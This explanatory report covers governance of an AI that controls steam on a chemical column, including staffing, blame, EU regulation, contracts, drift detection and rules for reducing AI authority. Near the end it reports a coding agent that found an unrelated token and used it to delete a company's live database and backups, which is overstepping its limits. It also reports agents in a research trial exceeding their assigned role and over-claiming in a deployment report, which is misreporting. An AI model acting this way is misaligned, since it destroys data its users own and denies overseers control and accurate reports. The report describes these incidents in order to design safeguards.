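For the steam setpoint, the principle would probably mean staying at approval or advice indefinitely, because the two-hour laboratory delay rules out unsupervised control. It would also prevent operators from trying automatic control in a narrow range while somebody is watching. A reasonable compromise is to allow supervised control only where automatic protection covers every disturbance that is too fast for a person, so that the operator supervises only what there is time to correct.

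### Staffing and consultation

Staffing one control-room post for 8,000 hours a year takes about five people. If each operator supervises four AI-controlled columns instead of one, the company needs about 15 fewer people for every four columns. This may well be worth more to the company than the steam saved, but it also removes most of the people who could take over.

Suppose each of the four columns needs a person to take over 20 times a year, for half an hour each time. Together they need 40 hours of manual control a year. If the takeovers are independent, one begins during another only about once every three years, so one operator seems enough.

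But all four columns share the same cooling water. If the supply is disturbed ten times a year and each disturbance requires a takeover on every column, the operator has to take over four columns at once ten times a year. The minimum crew should therefore depend on the worst shared disturbance that people have to handle, and on how many columns the fallback controllers can hold safely in the meantime. Only people who have recently practised running the column should count towards that minimum.

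A company can also choose not to depend on people taking over. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended shutting down automatically. On the example column, 20 shutdowns a year, each stopping production for ten hours, would take up 200 hours, or 2.5% of the running time. The company should compare that loss with the cost of keeping enough trained operators. If it counts the savings from a smaller crew in its business case but leaves out both costs, it overstates the AI's value.

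The quality of the job left to operators matters too. Bainbridge thought that one of the worst kinds of job was a boring one with a lot of responsibility and no chance to maintain one's skills. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a preliminary study in which operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they had varied work and a process they could control well.

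Managers should consult operators before choosing the AI's limits and the size of the crew. Operators can say, for example, whether five minutes is a realistic takeover time at four in the morning. They and their representatives should agree with management on the number of manual shifts, the minimum crew, and operators' right to switch the AI off without asking permission.

Operators also need an agreement about how the system's data will be used. The system records every refusal, how long each check took and every planted error that operators missed. If managers use these records to rank individuals, operators have a reason to accept proposals quickly and keep their doubts to themselves. Reporting the results by crew or by time of day would still show where checking is weak. The agreement should also cover what happens to people's jobs if the AI succeeds, since operators who expect to lose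 their jobs have little reason to help improve it.

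## Who answers for decisions the AI makes

Suppose the example column is running with approval before action, and a blocked line makes its pressure gauge read too low. As in the earlier flooding scenario, the AI proposes more steam when it should propose less, first 12.1 tonnes an hour, then 12.2. Both proposals pass the automatic checks, which rely on the same gauge. An operator covering eight processes approves each one within 20 seconds, and the column floods.

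The log has the operator's name beside both acceptances, but others contributed. The AI supplier, which builds and maintains the model, trained it on records with almost no flooding. The system integrator, which connects the model to the control system, wired the checks to a single gauge. The plant owner gave one operator eight processes, and the shift manager had nobody to share the work. After a flood, each of them has a reason to blame another, so they should agree on their duties before the first trial.

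### Duties at each stage

The table shows one workable division. Its last row is for comparison only, because the example column's ceiling rules out unsupervised control.

| Stage | Operator | Shift manager | Plant owner | AI supplier | System integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Runs the column as before | Makes sure nobody acts on the AI's output | Investigates disagreements between AI and operators | Explains forecast errors | Gives the AI read-only access |
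| Advice | Chooses and enters every setpoint | Makes clear that advice is not an order | Trains operators and measures the effect of the advice | Lists the model's known weaknesses | Displays the evidence beside each recommendation |
| Approval before action | Accepts or refuses each proposal | Keeps the number of proposals low enough to check | Provides enough staff | Reports errors found at other plants | Blocks any action nobody has accepted |
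| Supervised automatic control | Watches and intervenes | Keeps a practised operator available | Sets limits that are safe without a check of each setpoint | Helps at any hour if the model misbehaves | Tests the checks, watchdog timer and fallback controller |
| Unsupervised automatic control | Responds when called | Arranges who is on call | Shows that automatic protection is enough | Monitors the model remotely | Tests that alarms reach the person on call |

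As the operator's role shrinks, the owner, supplier and integrator have to do more of the work in advance. Under supervised automatic control, a bad setpoint within the limits may result from choices engineers made months earlier.

Four powers should stay in the same hands at every stage.

| Power | Who holds it | What the others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the operating limits | Plant owner, through its safety engineer | Operators and the supplier propose changes, and the integrator enters them |
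| Approve a move to the next stage | A safety engineer outside the project | The supplier provides evidence but has no vote |
| Switch the AI off | Operator or shift manager, without asking permission | The owner can order it, and the supplier can ask for it |
| Investigate a fault | Plant owner, through someone outside the project | Everyone else supplies records and answers questions |

National Law Review's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* recommends a governance committee with members from operations, IT, legal, compliance, safety and purchasing. Such a committee could keep these tables up to date, but it should not hold the powers itself, because each of the six departments could easily disown a joint decision.

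### The responsibility gap

Even when duties are clear, there may be nobody who deserves blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the manual. Someone who burns their house down with a candle they used properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because an explosion is not part of normal use.

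Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

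This argument doesn't fit the flooded column very well. The steam model is frozen, so the supplier could have found the error by simulating a flood. Matthias's own account of manuals suggests that the owner accepted the risk if the supplier had warned that the model treats flooding as a lack of steam, and that otherwise the supplier kept it. The argument is stronger for a model that retrains itself every night, although somebody would still have chosen to install it.

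Matthias also considers having a human expert check each output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because nobody would need the machine if there were enough experts. Requiring an operator to approve each of the AI's proposals before it is carried out is the same remedy, and it saves work only if checking a proposal is easier than making the decision. The operator of eight processes has 37.5 seconds per proposal, which gives them little of the control that Matthias requires.

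The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice with several forms, so people who don't deserve blame may still have to explain themselves or put things right. After the flood, the owner can explain why one operator had eight processes, and the supplier can correct the model. This is a convincing account of accountability, but it is less helpful to an operator who faces dismissal and wants to know whether it is deserved.

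Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, which is more useful to a plant because each gap needs a different remedy. A *culpability gap* exists if everyone took reasonable care and the gauge line blocked anyway. The plant can arrange compensation that does not depend on fault, but it can't close the gap by looking harder for a culprit. A *moral accountability gap* exists if the operator can't explain why the AI called for more steam, and better information on the screen would narrow it.

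A *public accountability gap* means the company can't give an inspector or the neighbours a proper account of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that more complex systems make it harder to assign responsibility afterwards, so the plant needs good logs from the start. The *active responsibility gap* concerns the time before the accident. If nobody was assigned to check the gauge line, or the person assigned didn't know the AI relied on it, the plant needs clearer duties and better training.

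### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can also fall on someone who had very little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because a maintenance worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position.

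The operators had no direct reading of the water level either. They inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room, the managers who kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance. Her evidence is mainly press coverage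 and official reports, which show how people explained the accident, but not how often operators lose their jobs or court cases over such failures.

Approval before action makes this kind of blame especially easy, because the log records who clicked to approve and when. For the example column, the investigator should also recover what the screen displayed, what the gauge read and how many other proposals were waiting. The operator could have avoided the flood only by distrusting a gauge that seemed to work. Blame would be fairer if the operator had dismissed an alarm about that gauge, since people working near an automated system can also be careless.

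### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to ensure, before anything goes wrong, that somebody can fairly answer for the result. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report, and it still has no generally accepted definition.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge of it, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility. The steam AI fails the first condition because it did not respond to imminent flooding, which is an overriding reason to cut the steam. It also fails the second unless somebody knew how the model behaves near flooding. The operator's two clicks satisfy neither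 condition, so an approval step alone doesn't provide meaningful control.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems. Industrial AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

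The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what a safety component is. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that only optimises performance, automates work or checks quality does not normally qualify. But any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. Without this exception, a supplier could avoid the high-risk class just by describing its product as an optimiser.

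The steam AI is meant to save steam, so it has no safety function. Whether its failure would endanger anyone depends on the plant. The owner could argue that the separate safety system handles dangerous pressure, but that argument is weaker if the AI triggers the system ten times as often as the operators did. Even if a failure would endanger people, the AI would be high-risk only as part of a regulated product, because a chemical plant does not supply water, gas, heating or electricity. It is therefore probably not high-risk.

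| AI system | Likely status | Start of the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-saving AI on the example column | Probably not high-risk | Do not apply |
| Safety component in a water or electricity supply | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery that needs outside assessment | High-risk, but machinery law contains the requirements | By 2 August 2028 |

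The European Union postponed the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service on the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and so are further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

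The exemption gives companies a reason to install AI early and then avoid improving it. It is also unclear when retraining a model counts as a significant change in its design.

### Duties of providers and deployers

The AI Act distinguishes the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the supplier, from the *deployer* that uses it, here the plant owner. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act permits fully automated operation, and that oversight measures can include built-in constraints the system cannot override.

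The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend use if it has reason to suspect a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. The Act sets no minimum time for checking a proposal, but an owner who expects 96 checks an hour would find it hard to argue that the operator has enough support.

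A plant owner can become a provider by giving an AI a new purpose that makes it high-risk. This could happen if a gas network started relying on an optimising AI for protection against excess pressure. The original supplier must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, and allow access for testing. Under the European Union's amended rules, the supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its AI into a high-risk system. Engineers should look for such a clause before they reuse a model.

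A much lighter duty applies even to the steam AI. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Machinery and product liability

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A software change can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures, so an integrator that adds AI to a robot or a press must check whether it has become the manufacturer. The example column has no moving parts and is probably pressure equipment, but its pumps are machinery.

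The Omnibus exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few articles still apply to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the Act. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

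The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight by design, quality management, logs and incident reporting, but the European Union did not include the deployer's duties in that list. A factory with an AI safety component in a machine may therefore have fewer AI-specific duties than a water company with a similar component in its network, though workplace safety law applies to both.

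The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after harm. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes a defect.

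Suppose the flood on the example column leads to a leak of hot liquid that burns a visiting technician. If a defect in the AI caused the leak, the supplier cannot reduce the technician's compensation by pointing out that the operator accepted both proposals. If the operator is injured instead, a court may reduce the compensation for the operator's own fault, so it matters again how much control the operator really had. The directive doesn't cover the owner's spoiled product, because only individuals can claim compensation under it and it excludes property used solely for business.

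The United States has no comparable federal law on industrial AI. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, applies its process safety management standard to plants with large quantities of listed hazardous chemicals. Employers must review changes in technology or equipment before making them and train the affected workers. They must also start investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release.

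Letting an AI write setpoints would presumably count as such a change, and nobody would have to decide whether the AI is a safety component. But the standard has no AI-specific requirements, such as a duty to guard against automation bias. EU rules on major chemical hazards also require companies to manage changes, so a European plant may have to follow both kinds of rule.

### What contracts and insurance must settle

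Under the law, companies' contracts determine who bears most losses between them. National Law Review describes a hypothetical car-parts manufacturer whose AI agent cuts steel orders because of a faulty demand forecast. The company may then face extra freight costs, a penalty for late deliveries and a dispute over minimum purchases. Without proper records, it may be unable to establish whether it or the vendor is responsible.

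The contract for the steam AI should therefore give the owner full logs in a format it can read without the supplier's software. Each entry should include the readings the AI received, the model version, the result of every check, what the operator saw and how the operator responded. Storing the logs for 96,000 proposals a year is cheap and a claim may arrive years later, so there is little reason to delete entries after six months.

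The supplier should have to get the owner's consent before every model change, explain what has changed and provide test results. Otherwise an overnight update could replace a model that the plant had spent a year testing. The supplier should also have to report serious faults it finds at other customers' plants.

The operator's right to disable the AI can conflict with how the supplier is paid. Suppose the supplier takes a share of the steam savings, and the contract requires the AI to run for 95% of the year. That allows 400 hours without it. If operators run one shift in 16 by hand to stay in practice, they need 500 hours, so the owner would break the contract even in a year without faults. The contract should exclude manual shifts and safety-related stops from any such target.

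Before signing, the parties need to work through examples of how losses would be divided. Suppose the flood costs the owner €200,000, the contract caps the supplier's liability at €60,000, and the owner's insurance pays for losses above the first €100,000. If the supplier pays nothing, the owner and the insurer bear €100,000 each. If the supplier pays €60,000 and the insurer counts only the remaining €140,000 as the loss, the insurer pays €40,000 and the owner still bears €100,000, so the supplier's entire payment benefits the insurer. A different policy could let the owner recover its own share first.

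The owner should also ask whether the insurance policy covers spoiled product when no equipment has broken, and whether it excludes losses from software errors. The insurer may want notice before the AI moves to a new stage, because it agreed to cover a column that people controlled. It may also object to a low liability cap, which limits what it can recover from the supplier after paying a claim. Once the insurer has paid, the companies may lose interest in finding the cause of the loss, so the contract should require the supplier to cooperate with the owner's investigation even after the claim is settled.

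## Running the system after the handover: changes, faults and taking authority back

Contracts and operating limits fit the column as it was when people agreed on them. After that, deposits build up, meters lose accuracy, suppliers change the feed and engineers update the software. Plant staff need to notice when the AI no longer suits the column, and their method for reducing its authority must still work years later.

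### What to monitor

For the steam AI, engineers could track these five measurements every week:

| Measurement | Normal value (invented) | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Readings outside the range of the training data | 0.5% of cycles | New feed or a faulty meter |
| Error in predicted steam use and impurity | Averages zero | The model no longer fits the column |
| Time with the setpoint at the edge of its range | 3% of cycles | A wrong model, or limits that no longer suit the conditions |
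| Operator interventions | Two a week | Odd proposals or a new crew |
| Switches to the fallback controller | One a month | Sensor or software faults |

Checking each reading separately misses unusual combinations. The training data may include very cold days and very high feed flows but no day with both, so engineers should also measure how far each set of readings is from the nearest set in that data.

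It is easy to misread why the AI spends time at a limit. If it holds the steam at the lower limit of 11.4 tonnes an hour for a third of the week, the project team may want to widen the range to save more steam, but the AI may be at the limit because it underestimates the impurity. The team should check its estimates against the laboratory results before anybody changes the range.

### A drift detector for steam use

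*Drift* is a loss of accuracy because the plant or its data no longer resemble what the AI was trained on. It is often too small to see in any one shift. A *cumulative-sum test* adds up small errors until a lasting change becomes visible:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the error in shift $t$, the steam the column used minus the steam the model predicted for that feed and product quality. The sum $S$ starts at zero. The test subtracts an allowance $k$ every shift so that ordinary errors don't accumulate, and it raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

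Suppose the errors on the example column normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10 tonnes an hour, and engineers want to detect a lasting increase of 0.10 in that average. A common choice is to set $k$ at half that increase, 0.05, and $h$ at five standard deviations, 0.50.

| Shift | Error $e_t$ | Sum $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.11 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 0 |
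| 5 | +0.14 | 0.09 |
| 6 | +0.08 | 0.12 |
| 7 | +0.19 | 0.26 |
| 8 | +0.06 | 0.27 |
| 9 | +0.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | +0.12 | 0.46 |
| 11 | +0.16 | 0.57, alarm |

From shift 5, deposits inside the column worsen the separation, so the column needs more steam. The alarm comes at shift 11, although no single error reaches 0.20. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this test gives a false alarm about once in 930 shifts, or roughly once a year. It detects an increase of 0.10 after about 10 shifts on average, while an alarm based on single shifts with the same false-alarm rate would take about 50.

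Real errors are not independent, because a cold week can push all of them in the same direction. Engineers should therefore test the threshold on a year of old data before using it. They also need a second sum, for negative errors, to catch faults that look like savings. If the steam meter starts to read low, for example, the column gets more steam than the reading shows, so the AI lowers the setpoint and recorded steam use falls.

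The prediction model has to stay frozen. If engineers retrained it every month on recent data, it would learn to treat the deposits as normal, and its prediction error would never build up.

An alarm about steam use may also mean that the limit on pressure difference is no longer safe. In the earlier calculation, deposits meant that the pressure difference went on to rise by 14 millibars after an increase in steam, instead of 9. The column could then flood if steam was increased when the pressure difference was 62 millibars or more, but the checking program still allowed increases up to 65. After this alarm, engineers should measure the rise again. If it is now 14, they should lower the limit to 60, which keeps the same 2 millibars for gauge error.

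### Which changes send the AI back a stage

Mining has had longer than most industries to work out rules for changing automated systems. Driverless haul trucks have worked in surface mines for more than ten years, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), recommends that mines approve each change to a system's design or configuration beforehand and test the system afterwards. It also recommends that they log every change, control who can make one, and periodically check for unauthorised changes.

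A collision at an open-pit mine in the same state shows what can happen without good change control. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how, on a night shift, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not expect the truck to turn. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not avoid a collision. The driver had minor injuries.

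A display in the cart could show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe Western Australia lists inadequate change management for planning and assigning roads as a contributory cause. There was no check, before the new road opened, that it was marked and that drivers knew about it.

This does not mean that driverless trucks are more dangerous than ordinary ones. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* reports that the incident rate for haul trucks of both kinds at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. Other changes at the mine may have contributed.

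For the example column, engineers can ask whether a change could alter what the AI proposes for given readings or what a given proposal does to the column. If it could alter neither, a *regression test* is enough, which runs the system on a fixed set of old cases to confirm that what worked before still works.

| Change | What engineers do | Where the AI restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New steam meter of the same model | Calibrate it, then run a regression test | Same stage |
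| Security update on the AI's computer | Regression test in which every output must match | Same stage |
| Feed outside the tested range | Collect a separate record for this feed | Approval before action, for this feed only |
| Different type of pressure gauge | Recalculate the limits and repeat the rig tests | Approval before action |
| Retrained model | Replay, simulator, then shadow operation while the old version stays in control | Approval before action |
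| New trays, the plates on which vapour and liquid meet | Repeat the hazard analysis and all tests | Shadow operation |
| Wider operating limits | Treat the change as a promotion | Same stage, with the old limits until approval |

The new trays are an example of a change that a regression test would not detect. The AI would pass because its answers are the same as before, but the same steam flow now has a different effect on the column.

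Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each move the average proposal by 0.02 tonnes an hour in the same direction, each looks harmless compared with the previous version, but together they move it by 0.2 tonnes an hour. Engineers should compare each new version with the one the safety engineer originally approved.

### AI that revises control logic

Change control becomes harder when an AI makes the changes. In the earlier proposal by Liu and colleagues, an agent writes an ordinary control program and rewrites it whenever the task changes. The paper suggests translating these programs into mathematical models so that software can verify their timing and the states they can reach.

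In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on a real sorting station with a conveyor, a robot arm and a camera. AI agents first built a program that sorted blocks without the camera. They then added visual inspection, and later revised the program so that the robot picked up only cubes. In the proposed process, agents work out what a new requirement affects, revise those parts and repeat the relevant checks before installing the new version.

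The demonstrated tasks worked, but the trials revealed faults that matter for revalidation. One version of the program kept reading the sensors while the robot moved, and another waited for the robot to finish. The records do not include a reason for the change. One agent wrote the robot's motion code itself, although its instructions assigned that job to another agent, and delegated it only after a reminder.

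A deployment report also claimed more than the agents had checked. It said the controller would detect every sensor event during image analysis because the controller had already sent the conveyor a stop command. The program did send the command, but detecting every event also depended on how quickly the belt stopped.

An agent that revises a program should therefore not decide which checks are relevant or whether the program has passed. Liu and colleagues leave open how agents can determine which old evidence is still valid after a revision. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts "self-evolving" agents at the top of a five-level scale and keeps them subject to validation, safety requirements and human governance, but it does not specify how much validation a revision needs.

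On the example column, the testing a revision needs could depend on what the agent changes. If engineers have already tested the fallback rule with steam-to-feed ratios from 0.29 to 0.31, the agent could choose a new ratio in that range after a regression test. If it adds a condition to the rule, the program is a new controller and has to go through replay, the simulator, the rig and shadow operation.

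Those tests limit how often an agent can usefully revise anything. If each revision needed two clean column-years, as the retrained steam AI did in the more favourable case, a company with ten columns could justify at most five revisions a year.

### A rule for taking authority back

The plant should write this rule before the AI takes control, when nobody yet has savings to defend. For the example column it might look like this:

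| Trigger | Who acts | What happens | What must be shown before authority returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails, or the AI has three proposals in a row rejected | Checking program | Fallback controller takes over | The cause, after which an operator switches the AI back on |
| An operator distrusts the AI | Operator, without asking | Fallback controller or manual control | An engineer has reviewed the log with the operator |
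| Nobody can explain a drift alarm within three shifts | Process engineer | Approval before action | A corrected cause and 30 shifts without an alarm |
| Pressure difference reaches 70 millibars twice in a month | Safety engineer | Advice | The corrected AI handles both events in the simulator |
| The AI causes a flood or a safety shutdown | Safety engineer | Shadow operation | A new hazard analysis and the full record for every later stage |

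Several people can lower the AI's authority, but only the safety engineer outside the project can approve a return to a higher stage. This is reasonable because an unnecessary reduction costs little. The AI saves about 0.12 tonnes of steam an hour more than the fallback rule, so an unnecessary week on that rule wastes about 20 tonnes, or €600 at an invented price of €30 a tonne. The flood in the insurance example cost €200,000, so preventing one such flood would cover the cost of more than 300 unnecessary weeks.

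Returning to approval before action works only if somebody has time to approve. If one fault affects all eight processes an operator supervises, they would face 96 proposals an hour, so the fallback controllers should take over instead. For milder problems, the Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests restricted operating modes. For example, the steam AI could stay at its current stage with a narrower range, such as 11.8 to 12.2.

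The triggers need numbers or conditions that people can observe. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports a collision that a company spokesperson blamed on a slippery road. The trucks were travelling at 27 km/h and 14 km/h, and nobody was hurt. The state's code had only general advice to cease operations "during adverse weather" and set no rainfall limit.

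Everyone must also be able to see whether the AI is still in control. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's mining regulator, describes a near miss that began when a communications trailer failed and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not restart, so two operators went to drive them away by hand.

In fact, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped only because the system kept a protective zone around nearby vehicles that had lost communication. Staff then deactivated the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communication, its zone disappeared, and the trucks resumed their previous command while the operators were trying to board. Each truck sounded its horn twice. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

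The trucks were in "exception mode", a temporary stop, and the operators did not notice the lights that showed it. DMIRS also found that earlier communication problems may have made people less alert to the danger. The missing safeguard was a latched stop, which would have kept the trucks still until a person deliberately released them.

A developer can also withhold authority before a system reaches any customer. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

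### Why reversal becomes harder

The rule works only if the plant can still run at the lower stage. In the first year it can, because the operators chose setpoints by hand until recently. But if the company later has one operator supervise four columns and employs 15 fewer people, it would need to hire and train about 15 operators before it could run all four by hand again for more than a few days. Until then, the written rule would still include advice and approval, but the plant would not have enough operators for either. It could use the AI, leave the columns on their fallback controllers or shut them down.

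Old equipment can disappear in the same way. The fallback rule depends on the feed meter and on a ratio that suits the column. If the AI works without that meter, a manager may stop paying for its calibration. New trays may change the best ratio from 0.30 to 0.28, and nobody will notice while the AI chooses the setpoints. When the AI fails two years later, the fallback controller uses too much steam on a column that floods more easily than before.

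Commercial promises are another obstacle to taking authority back. If the AI keeps impurity steadier than operators did, the sales department may promise customers a purer product. Returning control to the operators would then break a contract, so managers have a reason to explain away a drift alarm.

A plant can find such problems by running the column without the AI for one week a year, with only the people and equipment that would be available in a real failure. If operators use 3% more steam than the AI would, they will use about 60 extra tonnes that week. The safety engineer should also have to approve the removal of any person, meter or screen that a lower stage depends on. Some plants will decide they no longer need the lower stages, and they should then show that they can shut down safely whenever the AI fails.

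### How authority grows without a decision

An AI's authority can also grow without a promotion. Suppose an engineer widens the steam AI's range to 11.0–13.0 for a difficult feed in March and forgets to narrow it again. In June, the AI gets permission to adjust the feed flow. In September, it gets permission to change alarm settings because one alarm keeps sounding for no reason. Each change is sensible on its own, but the AI can now push the column towards flooding with both steam and feed flow, and silence the alarm that would warn the operator.

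Reviewing each new permission by itself would miss risks that come from combining permissions. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, so reviewers should consider what the AI could do with the whole set. MinterEllison's *NSW worker-protection guideline*, a law firm's commentary on mining rules in New South Wales, describes a similar risk, that controls weaken if a mine uses more autonomous machines without adapting its risk management.

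Sometimes nobody knows that a permission exists. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, had given it a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system.

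When a credential did not match, the agent searched for another way in and found an access token (a password used by software) in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a deletion command to PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, through an older interface that lacked a safety check. The command deleted the live data and the backups, which were on the same storage volume, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

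Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. In a statement quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, he said Railway had given no warning that the same token could delete production data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the single command the agent sent.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway's explanation that deletions through the website could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

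Several safeguards were missing. A token limited to web domains would have blocked the command, and a delay would have made it reversible. A backup on another volume would have survived it.

A plant can apply the same lesson by listing every permission an AI actually has, including those attached to passwords and tokens it could find. Engineers should test the list by trying forbidden actions on a copy of the system. Permissions should expire unless someone renews them. Under that rule, the wider steam range from March would have returned to 11.4–12.6 at the end of the month.
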